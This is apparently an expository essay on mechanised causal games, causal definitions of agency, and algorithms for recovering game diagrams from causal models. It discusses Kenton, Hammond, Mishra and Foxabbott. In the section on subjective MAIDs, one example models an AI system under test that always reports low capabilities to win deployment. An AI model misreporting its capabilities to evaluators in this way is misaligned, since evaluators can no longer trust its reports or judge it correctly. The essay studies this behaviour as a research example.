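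Hammond and colleagues use a gentler intervention for their own pre-policy example, again with half the workers hard-working. A lottery sends each worker to university with probability one half. A degree then carries no information about temperament, so the firm hires everyone, and the worker's average payoff is 5 − (0.5 × 1.5) = 4.25. The example also shows the difference between observing a decision rule and imposing one. Workers don't choose at random like this in any equilibrium, so we can't use the model to infer anything from observing them do it, but we can use it to work out what would happen if someone made them do it.

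The equilibrium in which the firm hires 40% of graduates is hard to represent in a model that must have a unique solution. The firm earns the same whatever percentage it hires, so its tie-breaking order would have to put exactly 40% first. If the lazy workers' cost of studying rose from 2 to 3, the same kind of equilibrium would require 60%, but the order would still pick 40%. A mechanised SCM with fixed tie-breaking therefore can't represent how this equilibrium changes with the payoffs. A rationality relation can, but it also admits the equilibria in which nobody studies.

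### Why the mechanisms are no longer independent

Causal modellers commonly assume that the mechanisms in a system neither influence nor carry information about one another. This principle of independent causal mechanisms makes it reasonable to replace one equation in an SCM and keep the others. For example, the equation for the cheese's location stays the same when someone salts the ice.

Agents break the principle in both respects. Salting the ice can change the mouse's decision rule. And if we see a well-informed mouse always head right, we learn that p and q are either both at least one half or both at most one half.

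In Hammond and colleagues' games, only decision rules can violate the principle, since the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes have no parents. Kenton and colleagues keep a weaker form of the principle, in which only decisions may have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. Under this form, an ordinary variable's mechanism could still respond to another mechanism through a non-terminal edge.

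When the share of hard workers changes, the firm's hiring rule changes, but the rationality relation that produces the rule stays the same, so something like independence also holds at the level of that relation. The prediction of −1.8 depends on the relation staying the same. If the real firm reviews its hiring rule once in ten years, 0.2 may be the better forecast for most of the decade.

Philip Dawid's 2002 graphs with parameter variables look like mechanised graphs without the mechanism edges. They correspond to the special case in which no decision rule responds to anything, so changing a variable's equation directly has the same effect as setting its parameter variable to a new value. Hammond and colleagues write that the two interventions are also essentially equivalent when there is a single agent whose decision rules don't depend on each other in a circle, but that they can differ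 when there are several agents. The mouse example suggests that the single-agent claim is too broad. The mouse is a single agent with a single decision, yet when the cheese moves to the left, the mouse eats 30% of the time if the change is to U itself and 70% if the change is to U's mechanism. The two interventions have the same effect when no decision rule responds to the mechanism being changed.

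Halbert White and Karim Chalak's settable systems are more closely related, and they can also represent optimisation, learning and equilibrium. They split each variable into a response, which is the value its equation produces, and a setting, which is the value passed to the other equations, so variables can depend on each other without circular definitions. But as Hammond and colleagues point out, the modeller must specify the algorithm by which agents choose and the procedure that selects one equilibrium from several. For the job market, this means describing how workers and firms arrive at one of the equilibria, and the model would then give a single number. This is an advantage when studying a learning algorithm whose code is available, but a rationality relation requires fewer assumptions when we know only that the firm responds sensibly to its circumstances.

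### When only some agents know

So far, either every agent has known about an intervention or none has. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lets each agent know about any subset of the interventions. An intervention is visible to an agent if the agent has a chance to adapt to it.

Every valid intervention can provably be broken down into four basic operations, each of which is itself a valid intervention: fixing an object-level variable or changing its distribution, doing the same to a mechanism variable, adding an object-level variable, and removing one. It is also proven that the operations can always be ordered so that each agent's knowledge corresponds to some stopping point in the sequence.

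To answer a question, one solves the game, fixes the decision rules of the agents who will learn nothing more, applies the next batch of interventions, and solves the game again for the remaining agents. Fully pre-policy and fully post-policy interventions are the two extremes. The procedure is intractable in general, but Mishra and colleagues note that so is almost any inference problem in Bayesian networks.

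The job market example shows why the extra detail is useful. At first, half the workers are hard-working, everyone studies, and the firm hires only graduates. The share of hard workers then falls to 20%. The following results again come from the original example's payoffs.

| Who knows that the share has fallen | What the agents do | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | everybody studies, the firm hires them all | 3.2 |
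| only the workers | the same, since studying still pays | 3.2 |
| only the firm | everybody studies, the firm hires nobody | −1.8 |
| workers and firm | one of the equilibria for a 20% share | 0.2 or 0 |

The worst result for workers comes when only the firm knows, which a simple choice between pre-policy and post-policy would miss.

For Hammond and colleagues, agents can adapt to changes in mechanisms but not to changes in object-level variables. Mishra and colleagues let agents see object-level changes too, which can alter the mechanism edges. For example, if every worker has to study, the firm no longer needs to consider how workers would have decided, so the edge from the worker's rule to the firm's rule disappears. Hiding degrees from the firm removes the same edge. The modeller therefore has to redraw the mechanised graph after each such change.

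An agent can even adapt to something false. A causal model can represent this by applying a change, letting the agent choose its decision rule, and then reversing the change before anyone else chooses. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each get one year in jail if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. Somebody falsely tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. She now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If she picks between them at random while Bob defects, the prisoners' expected total rises to 4.5 years, from 4 when both defect. But this result depends on Alice being willing to choose at random. Even under the false payoffs, defecting never leaves her worse off than cooperating, and it saves her three years if Bob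 defects, so any doubt that Bob will cooperate should make her defect.

An agent can also benefit from making an intervention visible. In another example from Mishra and colleagues, a leader has one action that is better for it whatever the follower does, and it gets 2 in the only equilibrium. If the leader publicly commits to its other action, the follower changes its reply and the leader gets 3. The mechanised graph represents this commitment as a visible intervention on the leader's own decision rule.

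### When agents disagree about the game

Mechanised games normally assume that all agents know the true values of the chance and utility mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a common prior, meaning that all agents start from the same beliefs, and they leave removing this assumption to others.

Game theory has long been able to represent some disagreement. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* distinguishes imperfect information (uncertainty about what has happened in the game) from incomplete information (uncertainty about how the game is set up). A Bayesian game handles incomplete information by giving each player a private type. In the review's deterrence example, the adversary is protected against retaliation with probability three quarters. The players still share a common prior, because their beliefs about one another's types all derive from a single distribution.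 Gonzalez-Soto and co-authors moved a little closer to causality with a Bayesian game whose outcomes come from an unknown causal model. Hammond and colleagues describe this setup as simpler and more restricted than their own.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) removes the common prior. Its model contains a set of subjective MAIDs, one of which is correct. Each subjective MAID consists of an ordinary MAID and every agent's beliefs about which subjective MAID is correct. Because those beliefs are about members of the same set, the model can represent what one agent believes about another's beliefs, to any depth. The only constraint is that agents know their own beliefs. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of the correct model.

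Their example is an AI system undergoing a test. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports either high or low capabilities. It gets 1 if a human evaluator deploys it and −1 if not. The evaluator can see the true capabilities and is testing for honesty. The evaluator gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for deploying nothing. But the system is certain that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. It believes the evaluator sees only the report, and gets 1 for deploying a system with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities.

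In the imagined game, there is an equilibrium where the system always reports low capabilities and the evaluator deploys it when it does. The evaluator would accept this because its average payoff is (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 5) = 0.4, which is greater than zero. In the real game, the evaluator catches a strong system lying and refuses to deploy it. The system expects to be deployed every time but is deployed 90% of the time. This behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium of either game. A common prior couldn't produce this situation, because the system could only be certain if the shared prior gave the real game probability zero.

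Foxabbott and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria exist in their model by showing that the model is equivalent to a type of game tree with incomplete information. But they consider these equilibria unrealistic when agents' beliefs conflict, because the equilibria are inconsistent with the idea that all agents know each other to be rational. They propose limiting the depth of the beliefs and solving from the deepest level up. In the example, one would first determine what the evaluator does in the game the system imagines, then the system's best reply to that, and then the real evaluator's best reply to the system.

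The extra generality makes it harder to translate between causal models and game diagrams. Each subjective MAID has a graph, but Foxabbott and colleagues define no graph for the structure as a whole, so there is no single mechanised graph that shows which decision rules would respond to a given change.

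## How is a game diagram recovered from a causal model?

Kenton and colleagues find the decisions and utilities by experiment. They assume that the experimenter has a list of variables, knows which of them are mechanisms, and can set and measure each one. Their Algorithm 1 uses the experimental results to draw a mechanised causal graph and mark its terminal edges. Algorithm 2 turns the marked graph into a game graph, which is provably correct under five assumptions.

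### What counts as an agent

Both algorithms rely on defining an agent causally, roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm, which is an agent, with a rock, which isn't. Each can be the best possible fit to its actual circumstances. A rock can be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and a firm can set the most profitable price. But the firm would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

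The definition develops the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's behaviour. An agent acts because of the consequences it expects, so changing those consequences should change how it acts. This test also distinguishes the effects an agent seeks from its side effects. A mouse that runs to the right also slightly warms the right-hand square, but it would still run right if the floor stopped absorbing heat.

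Laurent Orseau and co-authors proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if mentioning its objective shortens the description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition, because it uses only actual behaviour, may count accidentally optimal things like the rock as agents. The definition also fails when a system has very few possible behaviours. For example, "goes right" is already about as short as a description can be, so mentioning the cheese can't shorten it.

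A thermostat on its own isn't an agent. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a program's behaviour during training, in the same way. The finished policy generally isn't an agent, because it usually stays frozen after training and won't adapt to a changed environment. The training process is an agent, because retraining in that environment would produce a different policy.

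The same thermostat can therefore count as an agent or not, depending on what the experimenter gives time to change. An experimenter who rewires one heater and checks the next day finds no agent, but one who rewires every heater in the country and waits long enough for manufacturers to change their thermostats does. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight rather than a defect, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But nobody can determine whether a system is an agent until they specify its boundaries.

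### Finding the edges

Algorithm 1 begins with a method Kenton and colleagues call leave-one-out causal discovery. To test whether W directly affects V, the experimenter holds all other variables fixed, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it does for at least one setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from W to V. The procedure tests every ordered pair of variables, including mechanism variables.

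With everything else fixed, W can't affect V through a third variable, so any remaining effect must be direct. Fixing the other variables also lets the procedure handle cycles. In the job market, imposing a hiring rule breaks the cycle between the two decision rules, and the worker responds to that rule.

For the mouse, the experiments give the following results:

- **Object-level edges.** Changing D changes the distribution of X, and changing X changes the distribution of U. Changing D while X stays fixed has no effect on U. This gives D → X → U, with no direct arrow from D to U.
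- **Functional edges.** Each mechanism affects its own variable. Salting the ice, for example, changes how often the mouse ends up where it meant to go.
- **Mechanism edges.** The mouse's decision rule responds to the mechanisms of both X and U. Nothing runs the other way, because forcing the mouse to head left every time doesn't alter the ice or the cheese.

The mechanism edges follow from the advantage of going right over left, (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If q stays at 0.9 and p falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the advantage goes from 0.4 to −0.4 and the mouse switches from right to left. The same happens if p stays at 0.75 and q falls from 0.9 to 0.1. But if the experimenter fixed p at one half, the advantage would be zero for every q, and moving the cheese would have no effect on the mouse. Finding no effect at one setting doesn't rule out an edge, so the algorithm has to check the other settings too.

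Algorithm 1 then checks that the result has the form of a mechanised graph. Every object-level variable must have exactly one mechanism pointing into it, and no arrow may run from an object-level variable to a mechanism. For instance, the algorithm would stop and report an error if it found an arrow from the mouse's position in one round to its decision rule. Such an arrow could mean that the mouse was still learning when the measurements began.

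### Two tests for a terminal edge

A mechanism edge shows that a decision rule responds to something, but not why. The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but wants only the cheese. To distinguish what the mouse wants from what it only responds to, Algorithm 1 needs experiments in which some variables no longer depend on their causes.

Kenton and colleagues call the required change a structural mechanism intervention. It sets a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents. For example, to intervene this way on the mouse's position, someone could toss a coin each round to decide whether to carry the mouse to the left or right square, regardless of the mouse's choice.

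The intervention must be on the mechanism, not a surprise in a single round, because the mouse has to know about it.

Take a mechanism edge from W's mechanism to V's mechanism. It is terminal if it passes both of these tests:

1. Make all of W's children ignore W. V's mechanism must still respond to W's mechanism under at least one setting of the rest. If it never does, W mattered only for the sake of something further downstream.
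2. Make all of V's children ignore V, so that V has no effects. V's mechanism must now stop responding to W's mechanism. If it still responds, the response had nothing to do with what V brings about.

For the mouse, we can carry out both tests with the formula. The factor 2p − 1 is how much choosing right instead of left changes the chance of ending up on the right, and 2q − 1 is how much being on the right changes the chance of eating. A structural intervention on X makes the first factor zero, and one on U makes the second zero.

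The edge from U's mechanism passes the first test. U has no children, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still changes direction when the cheese moves. For the second test, the experimenter makes X ignore D. The first factor is now zero, so the product is zero wherever the cheese is. The mouse has no reason to prefer either direction and stops responding to q, so this edge is terminal.

The edge from X's mechanism fails the first test. X's only child is U, and if U no longer depends on X, the mouse is equally likely to eat in either square. The second factor is then zero, so the product is zero for every p. The slipperiness of the floor no longer affects the mouse's choice, because the mouse values its position only as a way to get the cheese.

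The second test rules out things that respond to a change but don't act for the sake of what their actions bring about. Suppose the weight of the cheese gradually warps the floor, so that a clockwork toy rolls towards whichever side usually holds the cheese. In the first round of experiments, the toy responds to the cheese just as the mouse does. But the toy still sets off towards the cheese when a coin toss decides where it ends up, so the edge fails the second test and the toy isn't an agent.

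### From terminal edges to players

Algorithm 2 recovers the game diagram from the marked graph without further experiments. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other object-level variables are chance nodes. The algorithm then ignores the direction of the terminal edges and gives each group of decisions and utilities they connect its own colour, which represents one agent. Finally, it removes the mechanisms and leaves the object-level arrows unchanged.

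The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from U's mechanism to D's. D is therefore a decision, U is a utility, X is a chance node, and D and U share a colour. This is the influence diagram the example started with.

The job market has two terminal edges. One runs from the worker's payoffs to the worker's decision rule. If the firm hires every graduate and nobody else, a hard-working worker studies when a degree costs 1 but not when it costs 6, because a job is worth only 5. The other runs from the firm's payoffs to its hiring rule. If everybody studies and half of all workers are hard-working, the firm hires graduates when a lazy employee costs it 2 but not when one costs it 10.

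The worker's utility is itself a child of the decision, so neither of the payoff settings that the experimenter compares in the second test can depend on education. For example, the worker might get 4 whatever happens in one setting and always get 0 in the other. Neither setting gives the worker a reason to study or not to study.

The worker's and the firm's decision rules also respond to each other, but the edges between these rules aren't terminal. The worker cares about the hiring rule only because offers affect the worker's payoff. The terminal edges therefore form two separate pairs, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents. If it coloured using all the mechanism edges, it would merge the worker and the firm into one agent.

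Kenton and colleagues also run the procedure on a system with no agents, the chain X → Y → Z. For example, X could be rainfall, Y the level of a river, and Z the flooding of a field. A dyke changes how the field responds to the river, but not how much rain falls or how far the rain raises the river. Algorithm 1 finds the two object-level arrows and the three functional edges, but no edges between mechanisms. Mishra and colleagues call such a graph an independent mechanised graph. Because the graph has no terminal edges, Algorithm 2 finds no decisions or utilities and returns an ordinary causal graph.

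The clockwork toy has the same SCM as the mouse but can only roll right. The procedure also distinguishes these two, because the toy's rule stays "right" for every p and q. The toy's graph is another case of the chain.

### The five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues guarantee a fully correct game graph only under five assumptions about the real system and the available experiments.

1. **Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group.** Link a decision to a utility if they belong to the same agent and the decision can affect the utility without going through another of that agent's utilities. The links must join all of an agent's decisions and utilities, and nobody else's, and each group must contain at least one of each. This makes the colours correct. If one person made two unrelated decisions with separate payoffs, no experiment could tell that person from two people.
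2. **Agents play best responses in every situation they could face, whatever mechanism interventions the experimenter makes.** This ensures that agents notice changes and adapt to them. It also allows us to read an arrow into a decision as information that the agent uses.
3. **Agents break ties in a fixed order.** An agent that is indifferent between several decision rules always picks the one that comes first in its order. Without this, an agent might change its rule for no reason, and the algorithm would mistake the change for a response.
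4. **Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.** This prevents the algorithm from labelling anything else as a decision.
5. **The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.** If a variable has no parents, the experimenter can set it to any constant. This supplies the experiments that the proof needs.

A mouse can easily break Assumption 3. For example, it might be so used to following the smell of cheese that it sets off towards the cheese even when a coin toss decides where it will end up. This mouse fails the second test for the same reason as the toy on the warped floor. Algorithm 2 would therefore find no agent, even though the mouse responds sensibly to the ice whenever its choice affects the outcome.

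Assumption 2 leaves out how the agent learns. Once a mechanism changes, the agent is assumed to have the best decision rule for the new situation. This is reasonable for a mouse that has had a thousand rounds to adapt, but much less so for a firm that rarely reviews its hiring.

Assumption 5 is demanding in practice, since the experimenter must even be able to reverse what counts as success for an agent. Kenton and colleagues worry most about Assumption 1, because it excludes some games that modellers care about, such as those in which two agents share a utility.

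### Why the result is correct

Theorem 1 states that if a mechanised causal game satisfies all five assumptions, applying Algorithm 1 to its interventional distributions and then Algorithm 2 to the result recovers the true game graph, including its arrows, node types and colours. The proof covers each of these three in turn.

Leave-one-out discovery finds the arrows into chance and utility nodes directly. Arrows into a decision are harder to find because the agent might observe a variable and ignore it. By Assumption 5, the experimenter can impose a decision rule that depends on everything the agent observes, so every information edge then shows up as a causal effect.

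Algorithm 2 finds every decision. For any decision D, by Assumption 1, a directed path leads from D to one of the same agent's utilities, U, without passing through another of that agent's utilities. The experimenter sets every variable on the path to copy the one before it and makes everything else ignore D. U is now 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0, so by Assumption 2 the agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last step, so that U is 1 only if the agent chooses 0, and the agent switches. It switches even if U's children ignore U, so the edge from U's mechanism to D's mechanism passes the first test. If D's children ignore D, all decision rules are equally good, and by Assumption 3 the agent does not switch. The edge therefore passes the second test as well, and Algorithm 2 labels D a decision.

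In the mouse example, this construction melts the ice, so that p = 1, and moves the cheese from always being on the right to always being on the left. The formula's value then changes from 1 to −1, the largest change possible.

**Finding nothing but decisions.** This part follows directly from Assumption 4, because a variable that isn't a decision can't have an incoming terminal edge. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than establishes, that only agents adapt for the sake of consequences. A thermostat's design adapts to what the heater will do, so anyone who doesn't consider the thermostat and its designers together an agent has to treat them as a counterexample to Assumption 4. They aren't a counterexample under the causal definition, which counts anything that adapts in this way as an agent.

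**Utilities.** The construction for decisions also identifies every utility, since by Assumption 1 each utility has a decision that can reach it. For the converse, suppose that W isn't a utility but a terminal edge runs from its mechanism to the mechanism of some V. By Assumption 4, V is a decision. By Assumptions 2 and 3, the agent changes its rule only if the change in W's mechanism affects its expected utility. All the other mechanisms are fixed, so any effect has to go through W. But W isn't a utility, and its children don't depend on it, so the change can't affect expected utility and the edge can't be terminal.

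**Colours.** The terminal edges are exactly the links in Assumption 1, pointing backwards from utilities to decisions, so each group they connect is one agent.

### Finding decisions with fewer assumptions

Few real systems satisfy all five assumptions. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 finds a given decision but may label other variables as decisions too. These conditions require the model to contain the agent's utility or a variable on a directed path from the decision to the utility. That variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make a mechanism intervention that changes which policy best controls the variable, and the agent must be able to adapt its policy in response.

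These conditions don't require the agent to be perfectly rational. A stubborn mouse that goes left only when q falls below 0.2 isn't playing best responses, but an experimenter who tries q = 0.1 will still see it respond.

The labels depend on which variables the model includes. If we leave U out of the mouse example, X has no children, so the edge from its mechanism passes the first test and Algorithm 2 labels X a utility. The mouse is still an agent, but it appears to want to be in the right-hand square for its own sake. Someone who relied on this model would expect the mouse to keep going right even after the cheese had moved.

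If we leave D out instead, Algorithm 2 labels the mouse's position, X, a decision. This is because how often the mouse ends up on the right depends on where the cheese usually is, but only while position affects eating. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of result and conclude that "decision", "utility" and "chance" have meaning only relative to a choice of variables.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the procedure for assuming that some variables in the model represent agents' utilities. The weaker conditions partly address this criticism, because a variable on the causal path to the utility is enough to identify the decision. But the algorithm then misidentifies the goal, as it does with the mouse that seems to want the right-hand square.

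*Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes a more basic criticism about the mechanism variables. In its first example, which has the same causal structure as the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent only if the modeller includes mechanism variables, although the versions with and without them are essentially the same causal model. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, made a related objection in a comment on the summary that Kenton and colleagues posted online. He wrote that the definition works well when the variables already fall neatly into object-level variables and mechanisms.

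I think that is right about what the procedure takes for granted.

Algorithm 1 can reject a division that produces arrows of the wrong kind, but the experimenter still has to propose the division.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids the problem by defining a measure on ordinary causal Bayesian networks. The measure is also graded, whereas Algorithm 2 gives the stubborn mouse and the perfectly rational one the same label.

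### What the edges leave open

Algorithm 1 holds all other mechanisms fixed when it tests an edge, so a mechanism edge describes how one decision rule responds when nothing else adapts. That response can differ when all agents are free to adapt.

For example, if the share of hard workers in the job market falls and everybody knows it, some lazy workers may stop studying because the firm has changed its hiring rule. An observer might conclude that the workers' decision rule responds directly to the share. Algorithm 1 avoids this mistake because the experimenter fixes the firm's hiring rule before varying the share. The worker's rule then stays the same, so the algorithm draws no edge from the share to that rule.

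Fixing the other mechanisms also makes the tests easier to interpret. The job market can have several equilibria, but a worker who faces a given hiring rule has a one-agent problem. The fixed order for breaking ties then picks out a single answer to that problem, so the algorithm can find the edges even if we don't know which equilibrium the players would reach on their own.

For the same reason, the edges don't show which equilibrium that would be. The mechanised graph is the same whether everybody in the job market studies or nobody does, and so is the game graph that Algorithm 2 produces from it.

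## How is a causal model derived from a game diagram?

Deriving a causal model from a game diagram requires no experiments, because the diagram already records who decides, what they observe and what they want. That is enough to work out which decision rules could respond to which changes. Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 3 does this using only the graph, without probabilities or payoffs, and returns a mechanised causal graph with the terminal edges marked.

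The hard part is finding the edges between mechanisms, which requires working out what the agent would need to know to choose the best rule for each decision.

### Strategic relevance

Koller and Milch solved this problem for pairs of decisions. Roughly, one decision rule is strategically relevant to another if changing the first can mean the second is no longer a best choice.

Hammond and colleagues illustrated this in 2021 with two self-driving taxis from rival companies. The leading taxi stops outside one of two neighboring hotels, one expensive and one cheap, and the following taxi sees where it has stopped before choosing. Guests of the expensive hotel tip more, but two taxis outside the same hotel compete for the same guests. The leading taxi needs to know the following taxi's rule for choosing a hotel. For example, if the following taxi always goes to the expensive hotel, the leading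 taxi should take the cheap one. The following taxi doesn't need to know the leading taxi's rule, because it can see where that taxi is.

The exact definition has to account for situations that never arise. Suppose the leading taxi always takes the expensive hotel, and the following taxi's rule is to take the cheap one whatever it sees. This rule is best because the following taxi never finds the expensive hotel free. If the leading taxi switches to the cheap hotel, the rule is no longer best. But the following taxi could have used a rule that was best both before and after the switch, which is to take the expensive hotel if it is free and the cheap one otherwise. The leading taxi's rule therefore shouldn't count as relevant.

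So the rule at decision B is strategically relevant to the rule at decision A if there are two policy profiles, "before" and "after", and a rule for A such that:

1. the rule for A is optimal before;
2. the two profiles differ only in the rule for B;
3. the rule for A is not optimal after, and neither is any other rule that agrees with it in every situation that had a positive probability before.

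Hammond and colleagues write "after" instead of "before" in the last condition, as they did in 2021. This must be a mistake, because the extra clause would then exclude nothing. Rules that agree in every situation that arises after the change also yield the same payoff after it.

### The s-reachability test

Nobody could check every pair of policy profiles. Koller and Milch replaced the search with s-reachability, a test that uses only d-separation. To find out whether the mechanism of a variable V is relevant to an agent's decision D:

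1. Give V a new parent with no other connections, to represent V's mechanism.
2. List the agent's utilities that are descendants of D.
3. Treat D and everything the agent observes at D as known, and check whether any path from the new parent to one of those utilities is open.

If there is an open path, V is s-reachable from D.

The test follows from what the agent has to calculate. Write pa for what the agent observes, d for an action, and u for the total of its downstream utilities. For each pa, the agent chooses the d that maximises

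Σ Pr(u | d, pa) × u

where the sum runs over the possible values of u. Utilities that D can't affect add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them. V's mechanism can make a difference only by changing Pr(u | d, pa), and d-separation shows whether it can.

The test is sound, meaning that it never misses a relevant variable. If every path is blocked, changing how V depends on its parents leaves Pr(u | d, pa) the same for every action and observation. The same decision rules therefore remain optimal, and an agent that breaks ties in a fixed order will choose the same one.

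The test is also complete, which means that if a path is open, V matters for at least one choice of probabilities and payoffs. An open path guarantees only that Pr(u | d, pa) can change, which isn't enough to prove completeness, because a change that raised every action's expected payoff equally wouldn't affect the agent's choice. Koller and Milch's proof therefore constructs a game in which the best choice changes.

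Even with completeness, V may not matter in a particular game. For example, the ice is s-reachable from the mouse's decision, but if the cheese is equally likely to be in either square, the mouse has no use for information about the ice.

Koller and Milch applied the test only to other decisions. In 2021, Hammond and colleagues extended it to chance and utility nodes, whose effect on the best decision rule they called probabilistic relevance. In a later paper, they dropped the separate name and treated all mechanism variables alike. The proofs need little change because a decision rule and a table of probabilities both specify how a variable depends on its parents, and, as Kenton and colleagues point out, Koller and Milch's construction does not depend on V being a decision. The arrows in the 2021 paper run from a decision to the decisions it relies on, but in the later papers they are reversed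 and run from a mechanism to the rule that responds to it.

Actor-critic learning, a machine-learning method, shows why it helps to include chance nodes. A critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an actor observes the estimates and chooses an action. The action affects a state of the environment, which determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues give the actor a utility that rises with the estimate for its chosen action, and the critic a utility that rises as its estimate gets closer to the reward. The state is s-reachable from the critic's decision because the reward affects how accurate the estimate is, but not from the actor's decision, because the estimates it observes fix its payoff for each action. If the environment changes, the actor adapts only because the critic's estimates change.

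### Algorithm 3

Algorithm 3 applies the test to the whole diagram.

1. Keep all the object-level variables and arrows.
2. Give each variable a mechanism variable, with a functional edge from the mechanism to the variable.
3. For each decision D and every other variable V, run the s-reachability test. If V is s-reachable from D, draw an edge from V's mechanism to D's.
4. Mark that edge as terminal if V is a utility of the agent who makes decision D, and some directed path from D to V avoids that agent's other utilities.

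The pseudocode in *Discovering Agents* leaves out the requirement that V be one of the agent's own utilities, although the prose and Lemma 3 both include it. Without it, the algorithm would also mark edges as terminal for variables that matter to the agent only as a means to its utility. In the mouse example, the edge from the position's mechanism would become terminal, and Algorithm 2 would then label the mouse's position a utility.

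Lemma 3 states that, under the five assumptions, Algorithm 1 finds an edge into a decision rule exactly when the s-reachability test predicts one, and that the edge is terminal exactly when the path condition holds. An experimenter can therefore check predictions derived from a game diagram.

The claim about terminal edges fails in at least one kind of case. Suppose a shop owner wants profit this year and next, and makes decisions about advertising and location. Advertising affects next year's profit only through this year's, while location affects both directly. By the path condition, the edge from the mechanism of next year's profit to the advertising rule isn't terminal, because the only path from advertising to next year's profit passes through this year's profit. Yet the edge passes both of Algorithm 1's tests. Next year's profit has no children to cut, so the owner still responds to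 changes in how it depends on this year's profit, but the owner stops responding if advertising has no effects.

This game can satisfy all five assumptions, since the two decisions and the two utilities form one connected group. The discrepancy doesn't affect which players Algorithm 2 finds, because the edge joins a decision and a utility with the same owner.

### The job market, edge by edge

The job market has two decisions, and each has four other variables to test. In the table, N is the new parent that represents the mechanism being tested. For the worker's rule, we treat temperament (T) and education (D1) as known and look for an open path from N to the worker's utility (U1). For the firm's rule, we treat education and the firm's choice (D2) as known and look for an open path from N to the firm's utility (U2).

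| Rule | Mechanism tested | Path | Mechanism edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| worker's | firm's rule | N → D2 → U1 is open | yes |
| worker's | worker's utility | N → U1 is open | yes, terminal |
| worker's | temperament | T blocks N → T → U1 | no |
| worker's | firm's utility | the collider U2 blocks every path | no |
| firm's | worker's rule | N → D1 ← T → U2 is open | yes |
| firm's | temperament | N → T → U2 is open | yes |
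| firm's | firm's utility | N → U2 is open | yes, terminal |
| firm's | worker's utility | the collider U1 blocks every path | no |

The path from the worker's rule to the firm's utility is the least obvious. The firm doesn't care about education for its own sake, but the worker's rule still matters to it after it has seen whether the applicant has a degree. Both the worker's rule and temperament influence education, so D1 is a collider on this path, and observing it opens the path. What the firm can infer about temperament from a degree depends on who chooses to study.

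The payoffs show what each edge means. Let s be the share of hard workers, and let h and l be the probabilities that a hard-working and a lazy worker study. Let g and n be the probabilities that the firm hires a graduate and a non-graduate. Then a worker should study if

5(g − n) > cost of studying

where the cost is 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm should hire graduates if more than one third of them are hard-working, which means that

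4sh > 2(1 − s)l

Each condition involves only the quantities that the table links to that rule.

The firm needs to know the worker's rule because its own best rule depends on it, even when the firm sees the same degree and has the same payoffs. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. If only hard workers study, the firm's condition becomes 2 > 0, which is true, so the firm should hire graduates. If only lazy workers study, the condition becomes 0 > 1, which is false, so the firm should reject them.

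The cycle between the two decision rules depends on who knows what.

- If the firm could also see temperament, T would block the path from the worker's rule to the firm's utility. The firm would hire hard workers and reject lazy ones, whatever rule the worker followed.
- If workers didn't know their own temperament, there would be no arrow from T to D1. A degree would reveal nothing about temperament, so the worker's rule would again be irrelevant to the firm. But the share of hard workers would now matter to the worker, who would study only if 5(g − n) exceeded the average cost, 2 − s.

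The cycle disappears in both cases. A game without cycles can be solved one decision at a time. In the taxi game, for instance, one can find the following taxi's rule first and then the leading taxi's best reply. To compute equilibria, Hammond and colleagues group decisions that form a cycle, like the two in the job market, and solve each group jointly.

To turn the graph into a complete causal model, we have to add the numbers from the game and, for each decision rule, an equation or a rationality relation.

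### How the edges depend on rationality

The s-reachability test assumes that an agent's rule is the best one for everything it might observe. A plain best response only has to maximise the agent's average payoff across observations, weighted by their probabilities, so the set of best responses can also depend on those probabilities.

Hammond and colleagues give a graphical test for this weaker requirement. A variable is relevant if it is s-reachable, or if, with nothing treated as known, its new parent is d-connected to something the agent observes. In the job market, the weaker requirement adds only one edge, from the mechanism of temperament to the worker's rule, because the worker observes temperament.

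Suppose again that the firm hires only graduates, so that studying earns a hard worker 4 and a lazy one 3. The average payoff is

4sh + 3(1 − s)l

If s is strictly between 0 and 1, the only best response is for everybody to study. If s is 0, the first term disappears, and any value of h is equally good. Changing s from 0.5 to 0 therefore enlarges the set of best responses, which is enough to make temperament relevant, while changing s from 0.2 to 0.8 does not change the set.

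The same edge matters more if agents accept rules that are good enough rather than optimal, which Hammond and colleagues also allow. Suppose the worker accepts any rule whose average payoff is within 0.1 of the best. A rule that tells hard workers not to study lowers the average payoff by 4s, so it is acceptable whenever s is at most 0.025. The worker's rule covers both temperaments, so a mistake that affects only a rare one lowers the average very little. The range of acceptable rules now shifts whenever s changes, not just at the extremes.

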